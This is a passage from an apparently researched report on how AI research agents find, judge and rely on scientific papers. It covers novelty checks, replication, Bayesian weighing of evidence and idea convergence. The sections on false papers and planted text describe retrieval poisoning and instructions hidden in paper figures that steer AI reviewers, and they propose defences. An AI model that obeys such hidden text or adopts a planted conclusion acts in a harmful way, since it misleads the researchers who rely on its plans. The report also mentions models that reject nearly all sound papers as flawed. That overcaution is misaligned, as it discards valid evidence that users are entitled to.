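The labels are a bigger concern, because a model decided which ideas were new. Human annotators checked 45 of the 400 ideas labeled new and agreed that 28 were new. They judged that earlier papers had done the other 17. After adjustment for how Liu and colleagues chose the sample, only about 60% of the 400 ideas would count as new. Some of the apparent false alarms in the audit were therefore correct rejections. AI Scientist v1 rejected 11 of the 17 ideas that the annotators considered already done, while CoI-Agent rejected two and ClaimNov none. But AI Scientist v1 also rejected 11 of the 28 that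 they considered new, so bad labels don't explain all of its false alarms.

ClaimNov rejected none of those 17 ideas, and it also missed many of the accidental duplicates among the 3,000 follow-up ideas. Of 407 follow-up ideas that a model had matched to an earlier paper, ClaimNov rejected 72, or 18%. Annotators checked 15 of the matched ideas and agreed that nine were already done. If that share holds for the whole set, about 244 of the 407 were real duplicates, and ClaimNov caught at most 30% of them. At these rates, it would stop between five and nine of the 30 copies in the example of 100 proposals, rather than 29.

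A likely reason is that a disguised paper still contains everything in the original, so their claims match closely. But two groups that have the same idea independently will describe it at different levels of detail and emphasise different parts, so the ratings tend to show partial coverage and the judge passes the idea.

The judge that read abstracts instead of claims rejected 55% of the same 407 ideas. In the sample the annotators checked, it rejected seven of the nine real duplicates, but also three of the six new ideas. A slightly simpler version of ClaimNov rejected one of the nine duplicates. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the list of claims makes the judge more lenient towards all proposals, including some it should reject. ClaimNov is a good choice when the main priority is to avoid losing new ideas. No check in the audit has yet been shown to stop most accidental duplicates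 without also rejecting many new ideas.

### When to repeat published work anyway

An agent may still have reason to carry out its plan after finding a paper that covers it, because the published result may be wrong or may not hold for the agent's model and data. *Deciding what to replicate* (2020) defines the value of replicating a claim by how much it would be worth to be certain of it and how uncertain it is now. A result therefore isn't worth repeating if nobody relies on it, however doubtful it is, or if many groups have already confirmed it.

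An agent can do this calculation roughly. Suppose it is about to spend $1,000 on training runs that rely on a published warmup length, and there is a 20% chance that the length is wrong for its model. On average, it would waste $200. A $15 replication is worth running even if it would reveal such a problem only one time in ten, because it would save $20 on average.

Problems of this kind are common in machine learning. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. In 2026, the AI company Hugging Face helped organise a 19-day event in which people used coding agents to check papers from that year's ICML. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. They disproved or disputed at least one claim in 23% of the papers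 examined.

AI safety research especially needs replication, because developers may rely on its results when they decide how to train or release a model. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would replicate such papers, lists five criteria for choosing among them: how much a paper shapes discussion of AI safety, how much other research depends on it, how likely it is to fail, how hard it would be to replicate, and how recent it is. On LessWrong, the researcher zroe1 estimates that a junior person can find out how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours. One of Chen and colleagues' agents, at about $4 an hour, would cost $40 to $100 for the same number of hours, plus computing.

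However, agents can't yet replicate results reliably. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result to reproduce from each. The best success rate was 41% when the agent had the paper's released code, data and trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code. None of the agents used one of the strongest models of late 2026, so agents that do would probably perform better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests that the agents often gave up too early.

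A failed replication by an agent like these is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80% of published results are sound, and an agent with the authors' code reproduces half of the sound ones and none of the others. It then succeeds on 40% of papers, which is close to the best rate in the study. After a failure, the chance that the result is sound falls only from 80% to 67% (0.4/0.6). If the agent has to write the code itself and succeeds on 15% of papers, a failure lowers the chance only to 76%. A success is much more informative, provided someone checks that the agent ran the experiment.

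To replicate a paper deliberately, an agent also has to keep the original settings, at least at first, and decide in advance how close to the published number counts as a match. An agent that duplicates a paper by accident will choose its own settings, and if its result differs, nobody can tell whether the paper was wrong or the different settings changed the result.

Most of the checks in the audit can only pass or reject, so they cannot recommend a replication. ARC's full version can advise a person to proceed, make the idea more distinct, or abandon it. Adding "replicate" to that list would be simple, and the check would already have found the paper to replicate. Since a single failure proves little, the agent should also report what it tried and allow for a second attempt. In the ICML event, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

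## Trusting weak papers too much

An agent can find the right paper, read it correctly and still end up with a worse plan, because the paper is wrong. Suppose the agent planning the warmup experiment finds a paper reporting that a new way of setting the learning rate makes warmup unnecessary. If the method doesn't work, the paper is a false positive, and the agent may drop warmup from every later run. If the method works but a paper reports that it failed, that false negative may lead the agent to abandon a good idea. The method might also work on a model with one billion parameters and fail on one with seven billion. A journal may have retracted (formally withdrawn) the paper, or somebody may have hidden text in it to steer any language model that reads it.

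### How far one paper should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much an agent should change its mind after reading one report. The calculation uses three numbers, and the values here are illustrative.

The prior is the probability, before the agent reads the paper, that the method works. A prior of 20% means that about one in five methods of this kind works.

Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. Here it is 50%, which is plausible for a study that compares a few training runs. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a study has about 50% power when the true improvement is twice the standard error of the measurement.

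The effective false-positive rate, here 10%, is the probability that a study reports success for a method that doesn't work. The significance threshold alone would limit it to 5%, but researchers raise the rate when they tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, or try several metrics and report the best.

Now imagine 100 such methods, each tested once. Twenty work, and the studies report success for ten of them. Eighty don't work, and the studies report success for eight. Ten of the 18 positive reports are therefore correct:

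P(works, given a positive report) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

The other 82 reports are null, meaning that the study found no effect. Ten of them concern methods that do work:

P(works, given a null report) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 12%

After a positive report, the method is only slightly more likely to work than not. A null report lowers the probability that it works only from 20% to 12%, because a study with 50% power misses half of the methods that work. If a working method would save $100, the expected saving after a null report is still $12, so a test that costs $3 is worth running.

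The next table keeps the prior at 20% and changes the quality of the study.

| Power | Effective false-positive rate | Belief after a positive report | Belief after a null report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

When a paper reports success, an agent should check how the researchers tuned the baseline and chose the metric, because the value of a positive result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The value of a null result depends mostly on statistical power, so the agent should check how many runs the researchers did and how small an effect they could have detected.

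A published success is weaker evidence when failures go unreported. Suppose five teams test the same method independently and publish only successes. If the method doesn't work, there is a 41% chance that at least one team reports success (1 − 0.9⁵). If it does work, the chance is 97%. An agent that knows only that a success exists should then be 37% confident that the method works, not 56%. The problem is worst for popular methods because they attract more attempts. It may also be growing. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) analysed 39 million papers and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release, although the timing alone doesn't show that language models were the cause.

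An agent also needs to allow for differences in setting. If it is 56% confident that a published effect is real, and a real effect has a 60% chance of carrying over to its own model and data, it should be only about a third confident that the method will help. For example, Anthropic's weak-to-strong method brought no clear improvement in the company's production training system.

### How often machine-learning papers hold up

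The replication efforts described earlier suggest that the effective false-positive rate in machine learning may be higher than 10%, but they can't be used to estimate it. According to Abid, the ICML reproduction event verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers it examined, though many of the other papers may be sound.

Huxiu's Chinese news article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes a smaller project by SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions, and completed full reproductions of 105. It confirmed more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases, and more than 80% in only eight.

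These figures don't show that the other 97 papers are false. SAI often ran into missing files, broken software and incomplete instructions, as well as results that didn't match. A claim that nobody can check is weaker evidence than a confirmed one, but it hasn't been refuted.

A paper's code can show how well the evidence matches the text. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Most involved incomplete code or a method that differed from the paper's description. The agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers.

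Peer review doesn't remove the need for such checks. In one trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper.

### How agents respond to a false paper

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this by planting false documents among the sources that research agents could retrieve. For each of 100 research questions, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents that supported it. They tested two open-source agent systems, each with three models. None of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusion without the planted documents, but 54.7% did with a single document. Reports that only mentioned the conclusion or argued against it didn't count as endorsing it.

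A document's appearance made a large difference. When the documents looked like papers from highly respected institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion. The share fell to 46.2% for documents that looked like papers from obscure institutions, and to 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts from respected institutions.

Timing mattered even more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they received them just before writing. An agent that reads a false paper early may still find evidence against it, but it has less chance to do so if it finds the paper in a rushed search just before a gate.

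The agents' models could recognise these documents as false when they had to check a single document, but often missed the problem during a long research task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, and those five included the three models used in the agents. In one of the two systems, Zhu and colleagues told the agent to verify what it read and had a second agent check the finished report. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 15–62%.

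An agent that finds one paper from a respected institution, and no evidence against it, should lean towards the paper's conclusion. But the agents in this study could have searched for contrary evidence, and they presented the false conclusion as their own. The study measured written reports, so it doesn't show how often a false paper would lead an agent to run a bad experiment.

Models also respond to prestige when the content is the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on equivalent articles labelled with different sources. In the research tests, the models consistently favoured venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a venue's recent papers. Instructions to ignore the source had little effect. The models were mostly small and are now old, but the larger ones tended to have stronger preferences.

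In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a language model reviewed the same manuscripts with and without the authors' identities. Showing the identities lowered the model's rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

A good venue can be evidence of quality. If careful reviewing cuts the effective false-positive rate from 10% to 5%, a positive report should raise an agent's belief in the result to 71% instead of 56%. But SAI had difficulty reproducing ICML oral papers, which suggests that an agent shouldn't assume a top venue makes that much difference.

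### Recognising a flawed method

An agent could rely less on prestige if it could judge a paper's methods for itself. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *Tampered ML* with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. The other was a copy with one flaw added, typically by changing about 2% of the text. In the warmup experiment, for example, a flawed design might change the learning rate along with the warmup length, so nobody could tell which one caused a difference in results.

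The models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose the sound design both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored about 78% to 79%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%.

An agent reading a paper usually has no second version to compare it with. When the models rated each design separately, Opus 5 did best, but it rated the sound design higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

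In many of their mistakes, the models identified the flaw but excused it. They treated a detailed description as a sign of rigour, or accepted a bad choice because it was common in the field. This is a serious weakness for an agent reading published papers, which tend to be detailed and to follow common practice.

The test somewhat understates the models' ability. Ebadian and colleagues removed many pairs that models found easy, and human reviewers' judgments suggest that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw. On the harder pairs, two models also scored higher when told that one design was flawed, and higher still when told the type of flaw. An agent may therefore do better with specific questions, such as whether the baseline received equal tuning, than with a general request to judge the paper.

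Some flaws are easier to find. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several models a paper on recognising gestures during drone rescues. Every model detected that the training and test data were not independent, a flaw that can make a system look more accurate than it is. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one well-known type of flaw in one paper.

### Retracted papers

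Retractions should be much easier to notice than subtle flaws because they are publicly recorded, but models that rely on memory still miss most of them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. Each model said that between 82% and 88% of the papers had not been retracted.

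Web access helps AI tools catch retracted papers, but only if they use it to check. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. Some questions were about the paper's topic, and others were directly about the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. None of the three tools designed for research answered all five correctly for any paper, perhaps because they relied on databases that missed recent retractions. All nine tools are old by the standards of late 2026.

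Better search can make the problem worse. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test of 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying which paper a question referred to. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly because it didn't find them.

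A fairly simple safeguard is to have a program look up each paper in a database of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's, before an agent reads it. The check doesn't remove what the model learned from the paper in training. It also does little for machine learning, where flawed papers are rarely withdrawn, according to Huxiu. An agent shouldn't treat the absence of a retraction as a sign that a paper is sound.

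### Text planted to steer the agent

A paper can give an agent false evidence, but it can also contain hidden instructions meant to control the agent directly. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarizes cases reported by Retraction Watch in which instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers. Someone could use the same technique on a research agent, for example by telling it to use the paper's method as its main baseline or to ignore a competing paper.

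Zhu and colleagues excluded planted instructions from their test, so the 54.7% figure reflects false content alone. Torres's cases involve reviewers and don't show how often a planted instruction would change a research agent's plan.

Developers can limit the damage by separating reading from acting. One model, with no access to code or compute, could extract a paper's claims, methods and results into a fixed form. The agent that plans experiments would see only the form. This would make it harder for a hidden instruction to reach that agent, though the first model could still write down something false. Removing hidden text from the body of a paper wouldn't be enough, because the known cases hid instructions in figures.

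### What happened when 936 agents built a literature

Agents increasingly read papers written by other agents, so the reliability of those papers matters too. The largest test is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Torres, Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on November 19, 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the test's design and results.

Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies. The project began with one human-run laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Most experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters,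 so other agents could check the results by running the code.

When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every one they tested. But the agents often misinterpreted their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. In the Bayes example, this is like lowering belief to zero instead of 12%. A later agent that reads only the abstract could then drop a good idea because of a study that was too small to test it.

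Fujimura found the same gap in papers from agents that chose their own research questions. A reviewer reran the code for all five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers. But in one study, the agent tested a correction that had almost nothing to correct, so a null result was largely predictable. Such a study has very little power, and its result should barely change anyone's beliefs.

The 936-agent study also shows how much it helps referees to run a paper's code as well as read its text. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation.

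An editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (about half) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A major criticism is therefore well worth testing, but it isn't a sufficient reason to reject a paper. Several criticisms may concern the same study, so these figures don't mean that half of the studies were wrong.

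Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That comparison deserves some caution because, according to Maier, two Gemini models made it by reading only the papers' text, and the advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. The same study tested 21 setups for judging papers from text alone, and all failed a basic check that used scrambled text.

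### Testing a claim before relying on it

A common reply is that an agent doesn't have to trust a paper, because it can test the claim for a few dollars. A good test can be more informative than the paper. Suppose an agent is 56% confident in a method after reading a positive report, and it runs a pilot with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Success would raise its confidence to 95%, and failure would lower it to 21%.

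Agents are also getting better at such tests. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not seen in training.

But a small pilot often has low power. If it has only 20% power and a 10% false-positive rate, a failed pilot lowers the agent's confidence only from 56% to 53%. An agent that then drops the method is trusting its own weak experiment too much, just as it might have trusted a weak paper too much. Some effects also appear only in large models or long training runs, so a small pilot can't detect them.

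A test can even miss the claim it is meant to check. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena examined a paper on helping language models process long texts. The experiment ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten mathematics problems and measured whether a second attempt improved its accuracy. It didn't, but the experiment never used the paper's method, so neither outcome would have been evidence for or against it.

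The agent can also make mistakes. In 63 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues studied, the agent wrote its own version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. If the final result is then wrong, the agent can't tell whether the error is in the paper or in its own code. Repeating the test doesn't always reveal which. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), 12 runs on four papers differed in how closely they matched the published numbers, and even in their rules for accepting evidence.

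Testing can also be expensive. SAI's full reproductions had a median cost of about $8,900 per paper, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each to reproduce. An agent can save money by testing only the claim its plan depends on, but even that may cost a lot if the claim is about large-scale training.

Finally, rerunning the original code can repeat the original mistake. In the 936-agent study, one agent found that the answers to a benchmark had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Another agent could have rerun the flawed code, got 91.7% again and concluded that the finding was sound. To catch such an error, an agent has to read the code and change the experiment, for example by replacing the test questions with new ones.

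### Dismissing sound work

An agent that has learned to distrust papers can trust sound ones too little. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods, and told them not to mention doubtful cases. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. GPT OSS 120B did so in 58% to 95%. When Thelwall checked the claims for 30 articles, only two had problems that seemed plausible.

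An objection that a model raises against almost every paper is very weak evidence of a flaw. Suppose 30% of papers have a serious flaw, and a model reports one in 99% of the flawed papers and 97% of the sound ones. After such a report, the chance that the paper is flawed rises only from 30% to 30.4%. If the agent rejects the paper anyway, it loses any evidence the paper provides. In the Bayes example, its belief in the method would stay at 20% when it should have risen to 56%.

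Excessive suspicion also tends to penalise honest authors. In the 936-agent study, the referees who objected to corrected drafts were responding to limitations that the authors had disclosed. An agent that rejects papers because of disclosed limitations will end up relying on papers whose authors hid theirs.

Hints about possible flaws carry a similar risk. Ebadian and colleagues improved models' accuracy by telling them that one of two designs was flawed, which was always true in their test. They didn't test whether the same hint would lead a model to invent a flaw when both designs were sound.

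Requiring evidence for each objection seems to help. In Iversen and colleagues' audit, the agent had to cite the passage and code behind each discrepancy, which then went through a second pass aimed at disproving it. The agent also wrote programs to check about half of its findings. When 11 researchers reviewed 120 findings, they judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Many of these discrepancies may not affect a paper's main conclusion, so an agent would still have to work out whether each one matters to its plan.

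## Whether reading first narrows what agents try

Reading even a sound paper can make an agent less likely to think of other approaches. Suppose the agent planning the warmup experiment first reads ten careful papers on experiments in which the learning rate rises linearly and only the duration of the rise varies. The agent may then also vary only the duration, without considering whether the rate should rise along a curve. Nothing it read was wrong, and no check for duplicates or flaws would catch the problem.

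An agent that settles for a familiar approach loses one chance to find a better one. This loss grows with the number of agents, because hundreds that run on the same model and read the same papers may all miss the better approach.

### Fixation in people

Design researchers call the human version of this problem design fixation. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked designers to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Those who were also shown pictures of existing solutions tended to repeat their main features, including deliberate flaws that contradicted the brief. Telling them to avoid particular features didn't prevent this.

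Later results are less uniform. Perttula and Sipilä found that common examples caused fixation and unusual ones did not, so literature searches that favour highly cited papers may make fixation more likely. Benami and Jin found that examples could stimulate creative ideas. Warnings sometimes reduce fixation. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave three of the 1991 problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that first learned about fixation and its effects showed less of it than a control group.

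The mathematician Richard Hamming warned in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that if you constantly read what other people have done, "you will think the way they thought". He advised researchers to get the problem clear and think it through before looking at anyone else's answers.

Language models may not fixate for the same reasons as people, so agents need their own experiments.

### What eight papers do to a model's ideas

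Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, a different group from the one that built BRED, ran the most direct test in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026). They asked ten open models for research ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. In one condition, the models received only the topic. In the other five, they also received the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers, chosen by a different retrieval method in each condition. Each method supplied ten sets of papers per topic, and each model wrote five ideas per set. Including those written without papers, the models produced 45,000 ideas.

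The researchers measured diversity by converting each idea into an embedding and averaging the distances between pairs. Their main comparison used four models from 2025. Ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written from the topic alone. But when the researchers pooled ideas from all ten sets of papers, four of the five retrieval methods produced ideas that were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than those written without papers. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations, made almost no difference, and its sets of papers were the most alike.

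Reading narrowed the ideas when the model kept reading the same papers, and usually broadened them when the papers varied. Average ratings for quality and novelty changed much less.

The models also relied on very few of the papers they received. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the words of an idea it had already written. They did this separately for the idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the largest measured influence on any of the four parts.

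Part of that influence came from the order of the list. Even when the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever one came first accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. An agent that reads search results in ranked order may therefore lean on the top result partly because it came first.

The benefit to diversity may be disappearing. The average effect of papers on the distance scale fell from +0.015 for the 2025 models to −0.015 for their 2026 successors, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without papers. Meanwhile, the quality advantage from papers grew by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

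These models did not choose their own searches or run any experiments. Two ideas can also use the same method even when their embeddings are far apart. Withholding papers doesn't guarantee varied ideas. Evans found that models that don't reason before answering produced similar scientific ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range.

### Convergence among alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers could also test their ideas, and one type of training dominated on each of their ten problems, though the type differed between problems. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed a technique from a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues, training the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

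Chen and colleagues also tested whether giving the agents different starting points would keep their ideas distinct. They ran three kinds of five-agent team on jailbreaks, each kind seven times. In the first kind, the agents started without a human idea. In the second, they all started from the same human idea, and in the third, each agent started from a different one.

They sorted the methods into eight families taken from the literature and measured how evenly the agents used them with Shannon entropy:

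H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₈ log₂ p₈)

Here p₁ is the share of recent methods in the first family, p₂ is the share in the second, and so on. An unused family adds nothing to H. H is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family, 1 bit if the methods are split evenly between two families, and at its maximum of 3 bits if they are split evenly among all eight.

The researchers calculated H for 11 consecutive methods at a time. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, the value that 11 methods split 4, 3, 2 and 2 among four families would give. Teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, the value when ten of 11 methods belong to the same family. Having five different ideas didn't improve the final scores either.

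Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' convergence on each problem to that problem's dominant literature. That is plausible, but the agents also shared a leaderboard, and their model had learned many of the same papers in training, so the study can't separate the effect of reading from other possible causes. For the ablation without the literature, the researchers reported scores but not diversity, so it can't show whether agents without papers would have tried more varied approaches.

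The agents may also have converged because the popular technique worked. In another test on sycophancy, the researchers allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents could use almost any data, but their best method closed just 4.5% of the headroom. The researchers then allowed one addition, an objective that trains a model to match the word probabilities of a teacher copy of itself. The best score rose to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted run. Of the methods that preserved the model's general abilities, 84% used the new objective. These were single runs, but the gap is large, and an agent that avoided the objective for variety would probably have done worse.

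People also converged on good mechanisms. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. Both cited some of the same papers, so even this agreement could partly reflect shared reading.

### Whether convergence hurts performance

Across the ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. Diversity averaged about half its maximum and declined slightly, while scores kept rising. On the problems about jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, after the latter had begun to perform better.

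The designers in Jansson and Smith's study kept features that made their designs worse, whereas the agents could measure a method's score and drop it. But the agents switched between two standard techniques, so the switch doesn't show that they would find a good method missing from the literature.

On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and most runs settled on one mechanism only later. Trying varied ideas early may have produced those gains, but early gains are usually easier anyway, so the same pattern could appear even if variety made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to control how varied the ideas were and compare the results.

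The novelty filter comes closer to such an experiment. Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking with this filter added. Before the agents could train a model, a judge with web search rated how surprising their proposed method was on a scale from 1 to 100. A method was more surprising if a researcher who knew the literature would be less likely to come up with it. Only methods rated above 60 passed. Each rejection used up one iteration, but the agents could resubmit any number of times.

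The filter changed what the agents tried. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the judges did not rate the experienced researchers as more original than the unfiltered agents. On the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, the filtered run beat the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking.

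In the behavioral audits, a second model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model over several turns to try to bring out the bad behavior. The novel power-seeking method made the model much safer than the ordinary method did, at every conversation length. The novel sycophancy method improved safety less than the ordinary one and left the model only slightly safer than it was without training.

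One filtered run per problem is too few to establish whether novelty generally helps or hurts. But the runs do show that the agents could produce competitive methods outside their usual range when forced to, so their convergence was at least partly a habit rather than a limit on their ability. In the sycophancy case, the audit exposed a weakness that the benchmarks had missed, so a good benchmark score isn't enough to recommend an unfamiliar method.

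### Agents that get stuck on their own work

Two papers from October 2026 found that agents can become anchored to their own earlier attempts. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent several times on the same tasks, which included packing shapes and designing a small image classifier. On one puzzle, the best scores from eight runs ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. A language model compared how the programs from each run worked. Programs from the same run tended to keep working in similar ways, forming what the researchers call an "idea basin".

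Their remedy is to start four agents and continue with the best one. After one-third and two-thirds of the budget, the system makes four copies of the current agent. Each copy keeps all the files but loses the conversation that produced them. The copies work separately for a while, and the system continues with the highest-scoring one.

Clearing the conversation and making copies together averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 13 tasks, compared with 0.47 for a single continuous run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs on the same total budget. Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the conversation alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The combination did worse than uninterrupted runs on a code-breaking task.

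Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, went further. They periodically deleted their agents' conversation, earlier programs and record of scores, then restarted them with only the best program so far. Before the first reset on a programming-contest task, a team's typical edit had shrunk from about 150 lines to 30. On another task, single agents used about two-thirds of their budget on turns that produced nothing to test. One agent said it had reached "the practical limit" at 1,710 processor cycles. It later reached 1,644, and a team with resets reached 1,077.

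In the clearest comparison, Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled on the contest task and, from the same point, either let the agents continue or made them forget. Each agent got 30 more proposals. The table shows the average improvement in the best score over three runs, and the average cost.

| Agents | Gain if they continued | Gain if they forgot | Cost if they continued | Cost if they forgot |
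|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four working separately | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four sharing their programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Results for the sharing team varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points after forgetting.

Neither paper tests the effect of reading the literature. Both varied how much of the agents' own past work was kept, and Tan and colleagues gave their agents only tools for handling files, so those agents had looked up no papers when they got stuck. An agent's history is also much longer than a literature survey, and unlike a survey, it contains the agent's own reasons for rejecting ideas and covers attempts at exactly the same task.

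Reading may narrow an agent's search through the same mechanism, since a model's next proposal depends on the text in its context, whether that text is a paper or an old conversation. But the results also weaken the case for blaming the literature. If agents narrow their search anyway, a long run that began with a literature review and ended in one family of methods might have ended there without the review.

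### Crowding around other agents' work

Seeing other agents' results can have a similar effect. Maier reports that in controlled trials within the 936-agent study, agents that saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. They did so even though a score contains much less information than a paper.

The same study compared 125 agent-written papers on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 human papers from major conferences. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of the human papers. Selective conferences favour papers that introduce something new, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. It also can't show how much of the gap came from crowding.

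In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied how agents' solutions change when they read one another's complete solutions. They tested teams on 11 optimization tasks, using either one model or a mix of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the different ways of working together, the average distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before they interacted to 0.229 afterwards, mostly in the first round of reading.

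The effect of interaction depended on how different the agents were to begin with. Under three arrangements in which agents revised or criticised one another's work, single-model teams scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than when working independently, while mixed teams scored 0.02 to 0.08 lower. Agents that already think alike have little variety to lose, so they may as well share what they know. However, the models are old, and in a separate test the advantage of mixing models nearly disappeared when the researchers left out one task.

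Ann and colleagues suggest that agents could share less, such as only scores or descriptions of methods, to stay more independent. They didn't test this, and the 936-agent trials suggest that sharing scores alone may be enough to reduce independence. But Chen and colleagues' agents did worst in the ablation when they couldn't see one another's results. Crowding around a leader can raise scores even while it reduces the number of different things agents try.

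### Planning before reading, and other remedies

One remedy is to have the agent draft a plan before it reads anything. It saves the draft, searches for prior work, and then keeps or revises the plan, giving a reason for each change. This is close to Hamming's advice. The draft also gives the agent something specific to search for. If the plan duplicates an existing paper, the agent has lost only a few minutes of writing, because it hasn't run any experiments yet.

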